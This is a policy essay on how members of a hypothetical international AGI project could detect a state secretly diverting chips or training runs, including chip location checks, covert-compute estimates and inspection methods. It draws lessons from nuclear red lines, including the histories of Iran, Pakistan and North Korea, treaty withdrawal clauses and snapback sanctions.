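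Location checks could shorten that delay. CNAS (2025) recommends that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip isn't in China, and that exporters notify the Commerce Department of exports and changes of ownership. A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from a chip less than about 150 kilometres away. With regular checks, members would learn within days if a chip had stopped answering or had moved.

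Location checks would also produce many false alarms, since chips break and operators switch them off. The AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. If 2% of them failed each year, 4 million would drop out, which is more than the scenario's forecasters think a covert project is likely to have. Inspectors would have to see the dead chips, because a member could otherwise report diverted chips as broken. Location checks also don't show what a chip is doing. If a member makes its own chips, they never cross a border, so the only early record of them is at the factory. Plan A would place auditors from both countries in the chip factories.

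### Inspectors, publications and staff

Refusing an inspection is the clearest of the secondary signs because members learn of it at once. A state that shuts out inspectors before it moves any chips gives months of warning, but it has a strong incentive to wait until the forbidden work is nearly finished. A government might also refuse in good faith, because some of the proposed monitoring methods would give outsiders access to a laboratory's algorithms or its customers' data. Members would learn more from a refusal if they had agreed beforehand which rooms and records inspectors may see, because refusing agreed access is much harder to explain.

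Research that suddenly goes secret can be an early sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped carrying work on nuclear fission, concluded that the subject had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. He was right, but he couldn't tell from the silence how far the Americans had got. The same inference would be much weaker for AI today, because companies already keep most of their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

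An agreement could make a laboratory's silence a stronger sign of defection by requiring publication, so that a laboratory that went quiet would be breaking a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in an interview that under Plan A companies would publish essentially everything about how they train models and what happens in their research clusters. Critics in the online discussion of the plan doubted that anyone could define "research" precisely enough, particularly if companies were trying to stay just outside the definition.

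Staff are harder to hide than papers, at least in large numbers. Few people have experience of frontier training runs, and many of them have public records as authors and speakers. If thirty of them stopped publishing and speaking within a year, a careful observer might notice. But their absence could have an innocent explanation, since people in this industry often change employers, and some join start-ups that operate in secret for a year or take permitted defence work. Interviews and whistleblower programmes, which Scher and colleagues also propose, can resolve some of that doubt, since one person may know what the project is for. A whistleblower may come forward in the first month or never, so members can't estimate a detection lag for this source as they can for construction.

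These signs are probably most useful together. An unlisted site with a large power supply is weak evidence alone. If thousands of chips from the declared stock have also stopped responding and a group of training specialists has moved to the same province, an innocent explanation has to account for all three. The gain depends on the signs being independent, however, and a single secret but permitted military programme could produce all three.

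### How large could a covert project be?

Plan A contains the most detailed public estimate of what these methods would miss. According to Alexander's summary, the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, most of them in data centres the size of small cities and the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo similarly estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large sites that governments could declare.

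The scenario's supplement on covert projects forecasts how much computing power China would hide if it began a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal and the United States carried out the plan competently. Summaries give a single number, but the supplement gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power at the start of the deal, hidden without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". The forecasters therefore see about a one-in-ten chance that the hidden share would be above 1.4%. Their median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, while the branch of the scenario in which China runs a covert project assumes about 500,000.

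| Case | Share of world stock | H100-equivalents, if the stock is 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80% interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario's branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median estimate | about 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the 80% interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Chips untraced in Alexander's summary | 1.5% | 3 million |

Alexander's 98.5% is therefore a cautious reading of the supplement, since it leaves 1.5% untraced, just above the top of the range. That 1.5% and the 1.5 million figure measure different things, and the 1.5% amounts to about twice as much.

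All of these numbers describe chips that would be missing from the records at the start, before any later detection. The power needed to run them could still reveal them. Running 1.5 million H100 chips would take about two gigawatts. Chips made by 2029 will do the same work on much less, but even a quarter of that is 500 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. Satellites would have a good chance of finding the chips if they were all in one place. A project with the computing power of 200,000 newer chips would be much less conspicuous.

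Recent smuggling provides a crude check on Plan A's range. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 3% of the world's stock had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, and public allegations account for a little under half of that. The rest is some 360,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6% of the stock, which is slightly above the top of the range. This doesn't refute the range. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and many of them probably run in commercial data centres that China would declare under an agreement. Inspectors with access to sales records could also trace chips that the public can't. But the comparison does suggest that reaching the middle of the range would take better enforcement than the export controls have had so far.

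The forecasters say that they remain substantially uncertain and that many on their team had different intuitions about covert projects. They think monitors would very likely find a running project of 500,000 chips eventually, but they are less sure without new tools such as reliable lie detectors. The range also depends on their assumptions, because a diversion that began three years before the deal could presumably set aside more chips, and a less competent American effort would miss more.

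In the discussion that followed the release, a reader who would rather dismantle the chip industry put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%. The reader also thought that most chips wear out after about five years, which would badly hurt a project that couldn't replace them, and that turning a smarter AI into military power would require robots and factories that others would notice. The AI Futures Project replied that the danger of a hidden stock of chips depends on what everyone else has. A covert project with 100,000 chips gains little while the open programmes keep growing, but it might gain a great deal if the rest of the world has stopped and given up its chips.

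A more serious dispute is over how long the hidden chips would take to matter. Alexander reports the project's calculation that a state using 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Readers asked why a covert project should need ten years for work that open laboratories would finish in about one. The answer was that computing power drives progress. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research and development, which is 200 times as much as a covert project with 500,000 would have. If this is right, members would have years to find a covert project they missed at the start, and a rule that triggers punishment when the first chips are diverted would be useful but not essential.

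The estimate of a decade-long response window may be wrong, because it depends on algorithms as efficient as the human brain staying out of reach. Another reader noted that 1.5 million H100-equivalents perform at least 1.5 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), and that by some estimates a human brain needs about one petaflop. A project that found such algorithms would then already have enough hardware for more than a million minds. Nobody knows whether these algorithms are within reach, and members could not learn from satellite images or customs records that a hidden laboratory had found one.

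### What triggers on chips and buildings miss

If more efficient algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 3,700 in three years and about 410 in five. If it used H100s, its power demand would fall from 140 megawatts to about five, and then to 0.6. A 140-megawatt site is visible from orbit, but a 0.6-megawatt site is an ordinary building. A trigger that tightened every year to keep up would eventually cover runs too small for anyone to observe. Alexander similarly argues that rivals who don't trust each other can no longer make a deal once university-scale hardware is enough to train a dangerous system.

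An agreement could slow the trend. Plan A would let AI progress mainly through more computing power, which is easier to count, and would hold back work on algorithms by regulating it and making companies publish their discoveries. A commenter who largely accepts the plan's reasoning believes that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Critics reply that publication would hand every advance to the covert project, and that researchers have long shared their best ideas freely, so removing the profit from secrecy may not discourage them much. According to one participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion, a member of the team has conceded that the slowdown would have to come mostly from regulation. The agreement's members would then have to police algorithmic research as well as hardware.

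A member can start a forbidden training run on a declared cluster, with no new building or purchase to give it away. Heat and power readings help little, because a cluster serving millions of users also runs hot and draws a lot of power. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, calls the growing stock of restrained chips "dry tinder" because a government could quickly redirect it if the rules broke down.

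Detecting this requires equipment inside the data centre. In one proposal, inspectors record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, then rerun the computation behind a small random sample of it to confirm that the chips did what the owner declared. If the inspectors own the machine that reruns the computation, they can read the code, but they may also learn the host's secrets. If the host owns it, the secrets are safer, but the inspectors can't read the code, and researchers are still working out how inspectors could be sure that the code isn't training a model. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of Plan A's hardware at a few billion dollars initially and perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. Alexander expects that it would take a year or two to get the technology ready. Until then, members would rely on inspectors' visits, and in the earlier example even a one-month lag was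 too long once a defector had the chips it needed.

**Training spread over many sites.** Ordinary large training runs need thousands of chips in constant communication, so they take place in one building or a few linked ones. Researchers are developing methods that need much less communication. One experiment, Covenant-72B, trained a model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on 20 separate groups of chips that exchanged only occasional updates. A frontier run would need thousands of such groups, and nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained in the usual way, so the loss of efficiency at larger scale is unknown. If it is small, members could not detect such a run by counting the chips in each building and would have to count a state's total holdings instead.

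A rule about who owns chips also misses a state that rents them. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes computing that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad, because American rules generally permit it. If a member of a joint AGI project rented computing this way, a cloud company in another country, perhaps one outside the agreement, would hold the records. The company could report a customer that rented far more than its declared work needed, earlier than any satellite could reveal it, but only if its own government required it to look.

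## What happened when nuclear red lines were drawn at early steps?

Early red lines, meaning limits that a state can't pass without risking punishment, seem to have worked best on governments that depended on the United States and had not started a nuclear weapons programme. They worked badly on governments that had already started one, partly because the states that drew the lines kept moving them. Iran is the longest-running example, and its dispute with inspectors over when it had to report a new nuclear facility is the closest precedent for a duty to declare computing clusters.

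### Close to a bomb without breaking a rule

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspection of their nuclear material, but they may still run reactors. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought this put the forbidden step far too late. His essay "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" appeared in *Foreign Policy* in the winter of 1976–77. Krepon (2009), in *Albert Wohlstetter on Proliferation*, calls it prescient, and Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, reprint it in full.

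The hard part of making a bomb is getting fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that explodes. Wohlstetter pointed out that a country could design the bomb and test its other components while it accumulated the material, and that no agreement on nuclear cooperation prevented this. Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and a civilian programme could bring it closer to a weapon in ways the rules allowed:

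| Where the plutonium is | What the country must still do | Wohlstetter's cost estimate, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| In spent reactor fuel | Separate it from intensely radioactive fuel by remote control | $75–100 million for a plant |
| In fresh fuel that mixes plutonium with uranium | Separate it in an ordinary laboratory without heavy shielding | $235,000 |
| Already separated, as a powder or solution | Turn it into metal, which takes a week at most | $1.4 million |

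Wohlstetter judged inspection by whether it gave timely warning, meaning that it detected a government's approach to a bomb early enough for others to act. Inspectors could account for every gram of a country's separated plutonium, and the country would still be a week away from having the metal for a bomb. That is too little time to respond, however quickly inspectors notice. Watching the agreed line more carefully would not help, so he concluded that governments had to move it. He wrote that accumulating readily usable material should itself be a violation, "whether accounted for or not".

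He also thought it a mistake to look for governments that had already decided to build a bomb, because a country could do most of the work for civilian reasons and decide later. Roberta Wohlstetter, his wife and a historian of intelligence failures, described how this happened in India. The Indian government decided in 1956 to produce and separate plutonium, long before it decided to build an explosive. By 1965 it had separated some, though it had no power reactor in operation. In late 1964 the prime minister evidently approved work that would shorten the time needed to build a bomb. The head of India's atomic energy commission put that time at 18 months, and by spring 1966 some Indians were claiming six. India did not explode a device until 1974. Roberta Wohlstetter argued that by then so little work remained that something as minor as a railway strike could have prompted the decision.

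India's preparations for a nuclear explosion had been visible for at least eight years, yet one expert on proliferation reported in 1973 that his American colleagues agreed India would not go through with it. After the explosion, Washington maintained that India had violated only Canada's interpretation of its supply agreement with India, and continued to offer nuclear help. An early line would have given years of warning, but it is hard to say whether a government so reluctant to punish an explosion would have punished India for the plant that made it possible.

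### Four weaknesses in a red line

In 2017 the political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller argued that red lines can have four weaknesses that let states get past them. A line is arbitrary if nothing distinguishes it from a point slightly further on, so a state can edge past it a little at a time. It is imprecise if people can disagree about what counts as crossing it. It is unverifiable if a state can cross it in secret, and incomplete if a state can reach its goal without crossing it. Most lines have several of these weaknesses to some degree.

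| Red line | Main weakness | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| No plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium | Hard to verify, since a centrifuge plant can be small; incomplete if it covers only one of the two routes | Iran built Natanz without declaring it |
| A cap on enrichment level or stock | Arbitrary, because nothing special happens at 5% or 20% | Pakistan passed a 5% cap |
| No nuclear weapon | Imprecise and hard to verify | Israel promised not to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and argued that an untested, unannounced bomb would not count |
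| No nuclear test | Incomplete, because a simple bomb may not need a test | South Africa built six bombs without openly testing one |

A nuclear test is the easiest red line to define and detect, but by then the state has a bomb. A ban on plants leaves years to respond, but is much easier to cross unnoticed. The choice between a capability trigger and a precursor trigger involves the same trade-off, and an early numerical limit is also usually arbitrary. A cap of 10,000 chips would invite argument over whether 10,500 justify sanctions. Altman and Miller caution that a weak line's weakness may not be why a state crossed it, since the state might have crossed a better one too.

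Pakistan's case supports that caution. American laws of 1976 and 1977 cut off aid to countries that imported enrichment or reprocessing equipment without accepting full inspection, which was in effect a precursor trigger. The Carter administration applied the rule to Pakistan in 1979. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington wanted Pakistan's help in arming the resistance, and in 1981 Congress waived the rule and approved a large aid package. President Reagan drew a new line at 5% enrichment in 1984, and within about two years American officials had concluded that Pakistan was over it. In 1985 Congress drew another line, at possession of a bomb. Aid stopped in 1990, and Pakistan tested in 1998. The first line was well placed and Pakistan had plainly crossed it, but Washington gave it up because it cared more about Afghanistan.

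### When does an undeclared plant become a breach?

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replied that it had broken no rule, and it had a case as far as the plant itself was concerned. The original version of Code 3.1, a standard reporting clause of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), required a state to supply a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material first entered it, and none had yet entered Natanz. Inspectors later established, however, that Iran had concealed earlier experiments with nuclear material, which was a breach.

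The IAEA had already recognised the flaw after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden programme. In 1992 its board adopted a stricter version, Modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build one or authorises construction. Iran accepted the new version in February 2003, when Natanz was already public. In March 2007, days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran announced a return to the old version, saying its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that neither side could alter the arrangement alone.

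The disagreement soon mattered. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, and four days later the American, British and French leaders denounced it publicly. Iran said it had decided to build there in the second half of 2007, and under the modified code it should have reported the plant then. Under the old code it could have waited until June 2011, because nuclear material entered Fordow only that December. The modified code would have required Iran to report the plant nearly four years earlier.

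It also made enforcement simpler. Fordow was too small to supply a power station with fuel but about the right size to make a bomb's worth of material each year, so outsiders argued about its purpose. Under the modified code they didn't have to settle that question, because an unreported plant was already a violation. Similarly, a duty to declare clusters would let members of a joint AGI project act on an undeclared data centre without first proving what it was for.

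The penalty was still slow. American officials said they had watched the site for several years before 2009. The IAEA's board censured Iran in November 2009, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions, which responded to more than Fordow, in June 2010. That was about eight and a half months after the announcement, close to the nine months that the earlier estimate of Iranian enforcement gave for a slow coalition.

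Members would also need to word the rule carefully if they copied it. Suppose a data centre takes 12 months to build. A rule that requires a report 180 days before the chips go in gives other members six months' notice, while a rule that requires one when the owner decides to build gives at least 12. For the fastest build, which takes four months, the 180-day rule gives more notice. The owner would have to report two months before breaking ground, whereas under the other rule it could report its decision, start work the next day and leave the others only four months. Outsiders may also struggle to date a decision made inside a government. Iran said it chose Fordow in 2007, but satellite pictures showed earlier activity at the site, and outsiders could not settle which work belonged to the plant.

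Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran promised to resume applying the modified code, which requires a state to give inspectors design information for a new nuclear site as soon as it decides to build one. It stopped in February 2021. In June 2025 it announced another enrichment site in a "secure location" without giving inspectors the design. After two decades, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency still disagreed on whether the duty to declare sites this early bound Iran. A joint AGI project could avoid part of this dispute by putting the duty to declare in its founding agreement, so that a member could escape it only by leaving.

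### The moving lines on enrichment

The European governments negotiating with Iran, backed by Washington, at first wanted Iran not to enrich uranium at all. Iran suspended most of the work in 2003 and 2004 and resumed it in 2006. The Security Council demanded another suspension that year, but Iran continued enriching. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas.

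The enrichment levels are misleading unless one knows how the effort builds up. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, and a weapon usually uses about 90%. Most of the work goes into the first few percentage points, because that is where the machines have to remove most of the unwanted uranium. The standard formula for enrichment effort, assuming natural uranium as the raw material and 0.3% left in the waste, gives these shares:

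| Uranium-235 content | Share of the work toward 90% | When Iran reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67%, the cap in the 2015 deal | About 59% | About that level in 2006 |
| 20% | About 89% | 2010 |
| 60% | About 97% | 2021 |

So a country that stops at 20% has done nearly nine-tenths of the work. A line drawn there looks cautious and leaves little time.

By 2012 the United States and Israel openly disagreed about where the line was. President Obama said Iran must not get a weapon, while Prime Minister Netanyahu said it must not get the capability to make one. Hymans and Gratias trace the disagreement to Netanyahu's assumption that having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb is practically the same as having the bomb. In September 2012 Netanyahu held up a cartoon bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it, just before the point where Iran would have enough 20% enriched uranium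 to make one weapon after further enrichment.

Singh (2012) welcomed this kind of precision in *Defining Our Red Lines*, arguing that defined lines help diplomacy and prevent conflict. He cited an estimate that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, was then two to four months. Iran stayed under Netanyahu's limit by converting part of its 20% uranium into a form less useful for a weapon and keeping the rest below a bomb's worth until it agreed to an interim deal in November 2013. But the limit covered only the stockpile, and Iran went on installing centrifuges that could enrich it faster, so its breakout time shrank even though the limit held. Altman and Miller would call this an incomplete line.

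Others drew the opposite lesson from the same years. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that governments destroy their credibility by constantly shifting their red lines. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, objects to the preference for tangible indicators, since the importance of a stockpile or a machine depends on what the government means to do with it. He is right that intent is what ultimately matters. But inspectors can't measure intent the way they can count centrifuges, and a rule that several governments have to apply together probably needs something they can count.

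### A deal built around one year

The negotiators of the 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, aimed for a breakout time (the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb) of at least a year. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, enriched to at most 3.67%, and to enrich with only 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges.

A rough calculation shows how those limits lead to the one-year estimate. Enrichment engineers measure effort in separative work units (SWU). Making 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90%, the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb, takes about 5,360 SWU with the assumptions above. The permitted stock contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235 and already took about 945 SWU to produce, leaving about 4,415 SWU to do. An old centrifuge does roughly 0.9 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550 and would finish in a little under 12 months.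 The real estimates also allowed for Iran reinstalling machines, which would shorten the time, and for start-up problems, which would lengthen it.

The breakout target had critics on both sides of the debate about the deal. Richard Nephew, who had helped negotiate its sanctions provisions, argued for the Center on Global Energy Policy in 2019 that a "sneakout" through secret plants was more likely than a dash at known ones, so access for inspectors mattered more than the breakout figure. The time left to respond also depends on whether one counts to enough material for a bomb or to a usable weapon. Brewer and Miller estimated in *A Redline for Iran?* (2021) that breakout time had probably fallen to a month after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran expanded its programme. They thought Iran would still need a year or two to produce a weapon that a missile could carry, but that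 extra time isn't very useful for enforcement, because inspectors don't track the later work and other governments would find it much harder to detect and stop. Members of a joint AGI project could make the same mistake if they counted the months between a trained model and a decisive advantage as time to respond, when nobody outside could see what the defector was doing with the model.

### Sanctions that returned six years late

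The 2015 Iran deal included a procedure, which diplomats called snapback, to avoid slow decisions. Any remaining party could tell the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote but could not veto the return of the sanctions.

The automatic procedure, which limited the final decision to 30 days, worked as written. Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025, attempts to extend the sanctions relief failed, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China called this unlawful. But the three European countries took six years to start the procedure after Iran first exceeded the enrichment cap in July 2019. Iran reached 60% enrichment in April 2021, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium at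 that level, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

The Europeans delayed snapback because they hoped to revive the deal, and because Iran could claim after the American withdrawal that it was only responding to someone else's breach. Washington tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had already left the deal. Snapback was also a single large penalty that could be used only once, which gave the parties a reason to save it. The Europeans acted about seven weeks before the power was due to expire, after Israel and the United States had bombed the enrichment plants. A series of smaller penalties might have been easier to use when Iran was enriching to 5% or 20%, though no government would have wanted to wreck the talks over the first few kilograms.

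Some analysts kept calling for a new red line throughout. In *Blocking the Breakout*, written for a Washington think tank that is hawkish on Iran, Noronha (2024) urged American policymakers to "identify, declare, and enforce" one. This was 18 years after the Security Council first ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium.

### Does pressure work better before a programme starts?

Iran and Pakistan are a biased sample because both governments went ahead. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* also covers governments that didn't. It combines a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions and detailed histories of South Korea and Taiwan.

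The threat of sanctions can deter most governments even when the sanctions actually imposed keep failing. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 governments want a bomb and would all start programmes if there were no threat of sanctions. Sixteen of them depend on American trade or protection, so a credible threat stops them from starting. The other four start anyway, suffer sanctions and continue. Anyone who studied only the imposed sanctions would see four failures and miss the 16 programmes that the threat prevented.

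The historical numbers are smaller but show the same pattern. According to Brown University's Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, roughly one every two years, but only a couple had started new ones since, as of 2014. The drop alone doesn't prove much, since the NPT came into force in 1970 and the Cold War ended in the middle of the later period. Miller's better evidence is that the decline came among countries that depended on the United States. But with so few new programmes after 1980, any estimate of the size of the effect depends on a handful of cases.

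Bell (2023) also credits sanctions with deterring new programmes, but lists them beside Washington's cooperation with Moscow and its efforts to persuade reluctant states to join the NPT. Those policies would have discouraged many of the same governments. In an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, reviewers broadly accepted his account of sanctions, and Julia MacDonald called it convincing.

Pressure can work even after a nuclear programme has started, as it did in South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant under American pressure in 1976, and Wohlstetter noted at the time that it had cut its nuclear plans sharply after American and Canadian loan terms hardened slightly. Miller (2014) argues in his doctoral thesis that a credible threat can stop a running programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance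 of sanctions. Once Washington corrects that misjudgement, the government behaves as it would have if it had known the risk from the start.

In a joint AGI project, early detection would therefore help most against a member that had misjudged the others' resolve.

A threat also needs a promise to lift the penalty if the target complies. Miller (2019) argues that targets have no reason to stop unless sanctions relief is prompt and meaningful, and that the United States sometimes undermines the offer by first demanding changes on unrelated issues. Iran kept to the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal and got relief, but lost much of it when the United States withdrew. A government penalized for an early step toward leaving an AGI project may reasonably wonder whether dismantling its cluster would end the penalty.

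### Enrichment plants and computing clusters

The closest parallel is latent capability, meaning permitted capacity that a state could quickly turn to a forbidden use. Wohlstetter worried about countries legally holding plutonium that they could turn into bomb metal within a week. A member of a joint AGI project with a large declared cluster on its territory would be in much the same position. Applied to AGI, his remedy would be a limit on how much computing power anyone may hold.

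The comparison is much weaker when it comes to spotting suspicious purchases. Only about a dozen countries enrich uranium on any scale, so a new buyer of centrifuge parts attracts attention at once, whereas thousands of companies buy AI chips for ordinary business. Policy created some of this difference, though. In the 1970s many governments considered plutonium separation a normal part of a nuclear industry, and Wohlstetter spent much of his essay arguing that nobody needed it. He calculated that even free separation would change the price of nuclear electricity by only 1–2%. He proposed selling reactor fuel on equal terms to any country that gave up the dangerous plants. A joint AGI project could likewise offer members computing time in shared data centres, and a member that insisted on its own large cluster would then look more suspicious. But members would be giving up far more than countries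 that gave up plutonium, which cost them almost nothing, because an AI cluster may be among the most profitable things a country could build.

Civilian nuclear programmes can also make a government easier to deter. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a country with nuclear power has more to lose from sanctions, and that others are more likely to notice a weapons programme alongside it. The sanctions argument probably applies to AI, since a country with a big cloud industry has customers and chip deliveries to lose. The detection argument may not, because reactors bring inspectors who can tell fuel from bomb material, whereas a forbidden training run could be hidden among the thousands of similar machines in a large AI industry.

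The nuclear negotiators could also rely on known physics. The amount of material a bomb needs and the work a given centrifuge does stay roughly the same from year to year, which made the arithmetic behind the 2015 deal possible. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, because the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling and nobody knows how much ability gives a decisive advantage.

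Governments got the science of a nuclear red line wrong even though the physics was stable. An American report of 1946 proposed that an international authority own every dangerous nuclear activity, much as a joint AGI project might own dangerous AI work. It predicted two to three years' warning of a breach, partly in the hope that plutonium left long enough in a reactor would be useless in bombs. Within a month, a committee of scientists from the wartime bomb project corrected this, saying that such plutonium would make a less effective weapon, which still understated the danger. The Soviet Union rejected the plan for other reasons. Thirty years later, Wohlstetter was still collecting statements from French, German and Swedish officials who relied on the old belief. AI researchers revise their ideas about which systems are dangerous much more often, so a treaty limit could be out of date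 before the members finish ratifying it.

The nuclear timetable was also slower than the one in the earlier AI example. Fordow took about four years from Iran's stated decision to its first enrichment, which left time for a year of diplomacy. In the AI example, a member reaches decisive advantage 20 months after the first construction work, or in eight months if it diverts chips it already has. A coalition that moved at the pace of the Iranian case would act too late in either scenario.

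Finally, the sanctions that Miller credits worked on countries that depended on the United States. The members most capable of defecting from a joint AGI project would be the United States itself and China. Neither depends on the other members the way South Korea depended on Washington, although both need foreign suppliers. American chip designers rely heavily on factories in Taiwan, and the most advanced factories everywhere rely on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Sanctions on either country for early steps would probably have to work through those suppliers, and their governments would need to be willing to act against a much larger power.

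## Should a notice of withdrawal count as a trigger?

Members don't have to detect a notice of withdrawal, but leaving is usually lawful, so they would have weak grounds for punishing it. They could reasonably respond to a notice by starting inspections and recovering shared chips. Sanctions make more sense against a member that obstructs those steps or broke the agreement before announcing its exit.

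### How treaties let states leave

Arms treaties usually let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests. They differ mainly in how long the state must wait and whom it must tell.

| Agreement | Notice | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Three months | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Written reasons to all members and the UN Security Council |
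| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Written reasons to the other side |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Six months | Written reasons to the other side |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996, not in force) | Six months | Written reasons to members and the Security Council |

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, each time six months after giving notice. Russia called the first decision a mistake but had no legal way to prevent either exit.

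Lawyers disagree about who may judge a state's reasons for withdrawing. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who negotiated the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union, argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that the drafters required notice to the Security Council so that it could assess the reasons and deal with any threat to peace. Brazil complained during the talks that this would restrict the right to leave, and the Soviet delegate agreed that it would. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, reads the clause as leaving the decision to the withdrawing state. International custom may require that state to act in good faith, but the treaty has no procedure for checking. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because both accounts accept that the Council can act against even a valid withdrawal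 if it threatens peace, unless a permanent member vetoes the action.

### North Korea leaves twice

North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn from the NPT. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the dispute began in 1992, when inspectors found that the country's declared plutonium did not match its nuclear waste. They asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused.

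| Date | North Korea | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 1993 | Gives notice of withdrawal | |
| 1 April 1993 | | The IAEA's board finds a breach and reports it to the Security Council |
| 11 May 1993 | | The Council calls on North Korea to comply, but does not order it to |
| 11 June 1993 | Suspends its withdrawal, one day before it takes effect | |
| October 1994 | Agrees to freeze its plutonium plants | Washington promises to arrange new power reactors |
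| October 2002 | Admits to a secret enrichment programme, according to Washington | The United States and its partners stop fuel oil deliveries from December |
| 27 December 2002 | Orders inspectors out | |
| 10 January 2003 | Announces withdrawal, effective the next day | The Council takes no action |
| 9 October 2006 | Tests a nuclear weapon | The Council imposes binding sanctions five days later |

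The notice period was useful in 1993 because it gave negotiators a deadline. According to a UN account, American persuasion led North Korea to suspend its withdrawal at the last minute. Inspectors kept some access for almost ten years, though never enough to establish how much plutonium North Korea had made.

North Korea announced its exit in 2003, so nobody needed time to detect it, but the UN Security Council still took 45 months to impose its first binding sanctions. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018), Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections department when North Korea left, blames the delay mainly on China, which feared that harsh sanctions would bring down the regime and send refugees across its border. He thinks the sanctions were too mild as well as too late. Earlier sanctions might also have failed, because North Korea traded little with the countries most eager to punish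 it, and China, which could have hurt it most, didn't want to.

North Korea also exploited the suspension of its 1993 notice, claiming in 2003 that it had already served 89 days and had only one left. VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003) reported that Japan still considered North Korea bound by the treaty that April. Diplomats at later NPT conferences avoided deciding whether it was still a member by keeping its nameplate behind the chair's desk instead of displaying or discarding it. A joint AGI project could close this loophole with one sentence requiring a state that takes back its notice to start again from the first day if it later decides to leave.

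### Agreeing on the response beforehand

In September 2009 the UN Security Council (2009) adopted resolution 1887, its main general response to withdrawal from the NPT. It promised to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged countries that sell nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back, and urged them to require that inspections of their exports continue after a buyer leaves the treaty. Goldschmidt points out that the resolution isn't binding and that its provisions on continued inspection don't cover material and plants that a country produced itself.

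He proposes a binding resolution, adopted before anyone leaves, that would treat any notice of withdrawal as a threat to international peace. The Security Council would meet at once to choose measures that would apply from the day the exit took effect. The five permanent members would also declare that none of them intends to veto those measures alone. The declaration wouldn't bind them, but a state planning to leave could count less on a single ally's veto.

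Goldschmidt's plan is only partly automatic, since the Council would still have to agree on the sanctions. A fully automatic version would save more time, but New Paradigms Forum's *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* sets out a constitutional objection to it. If a finding by the IAEA's board triggered penalties, the board would in effect make a decision that the UN Charter gives to the Council. This objection is weaker for a notice of withdrawal, because the leaving state triggers the penalties itself and no board has to judge anything.

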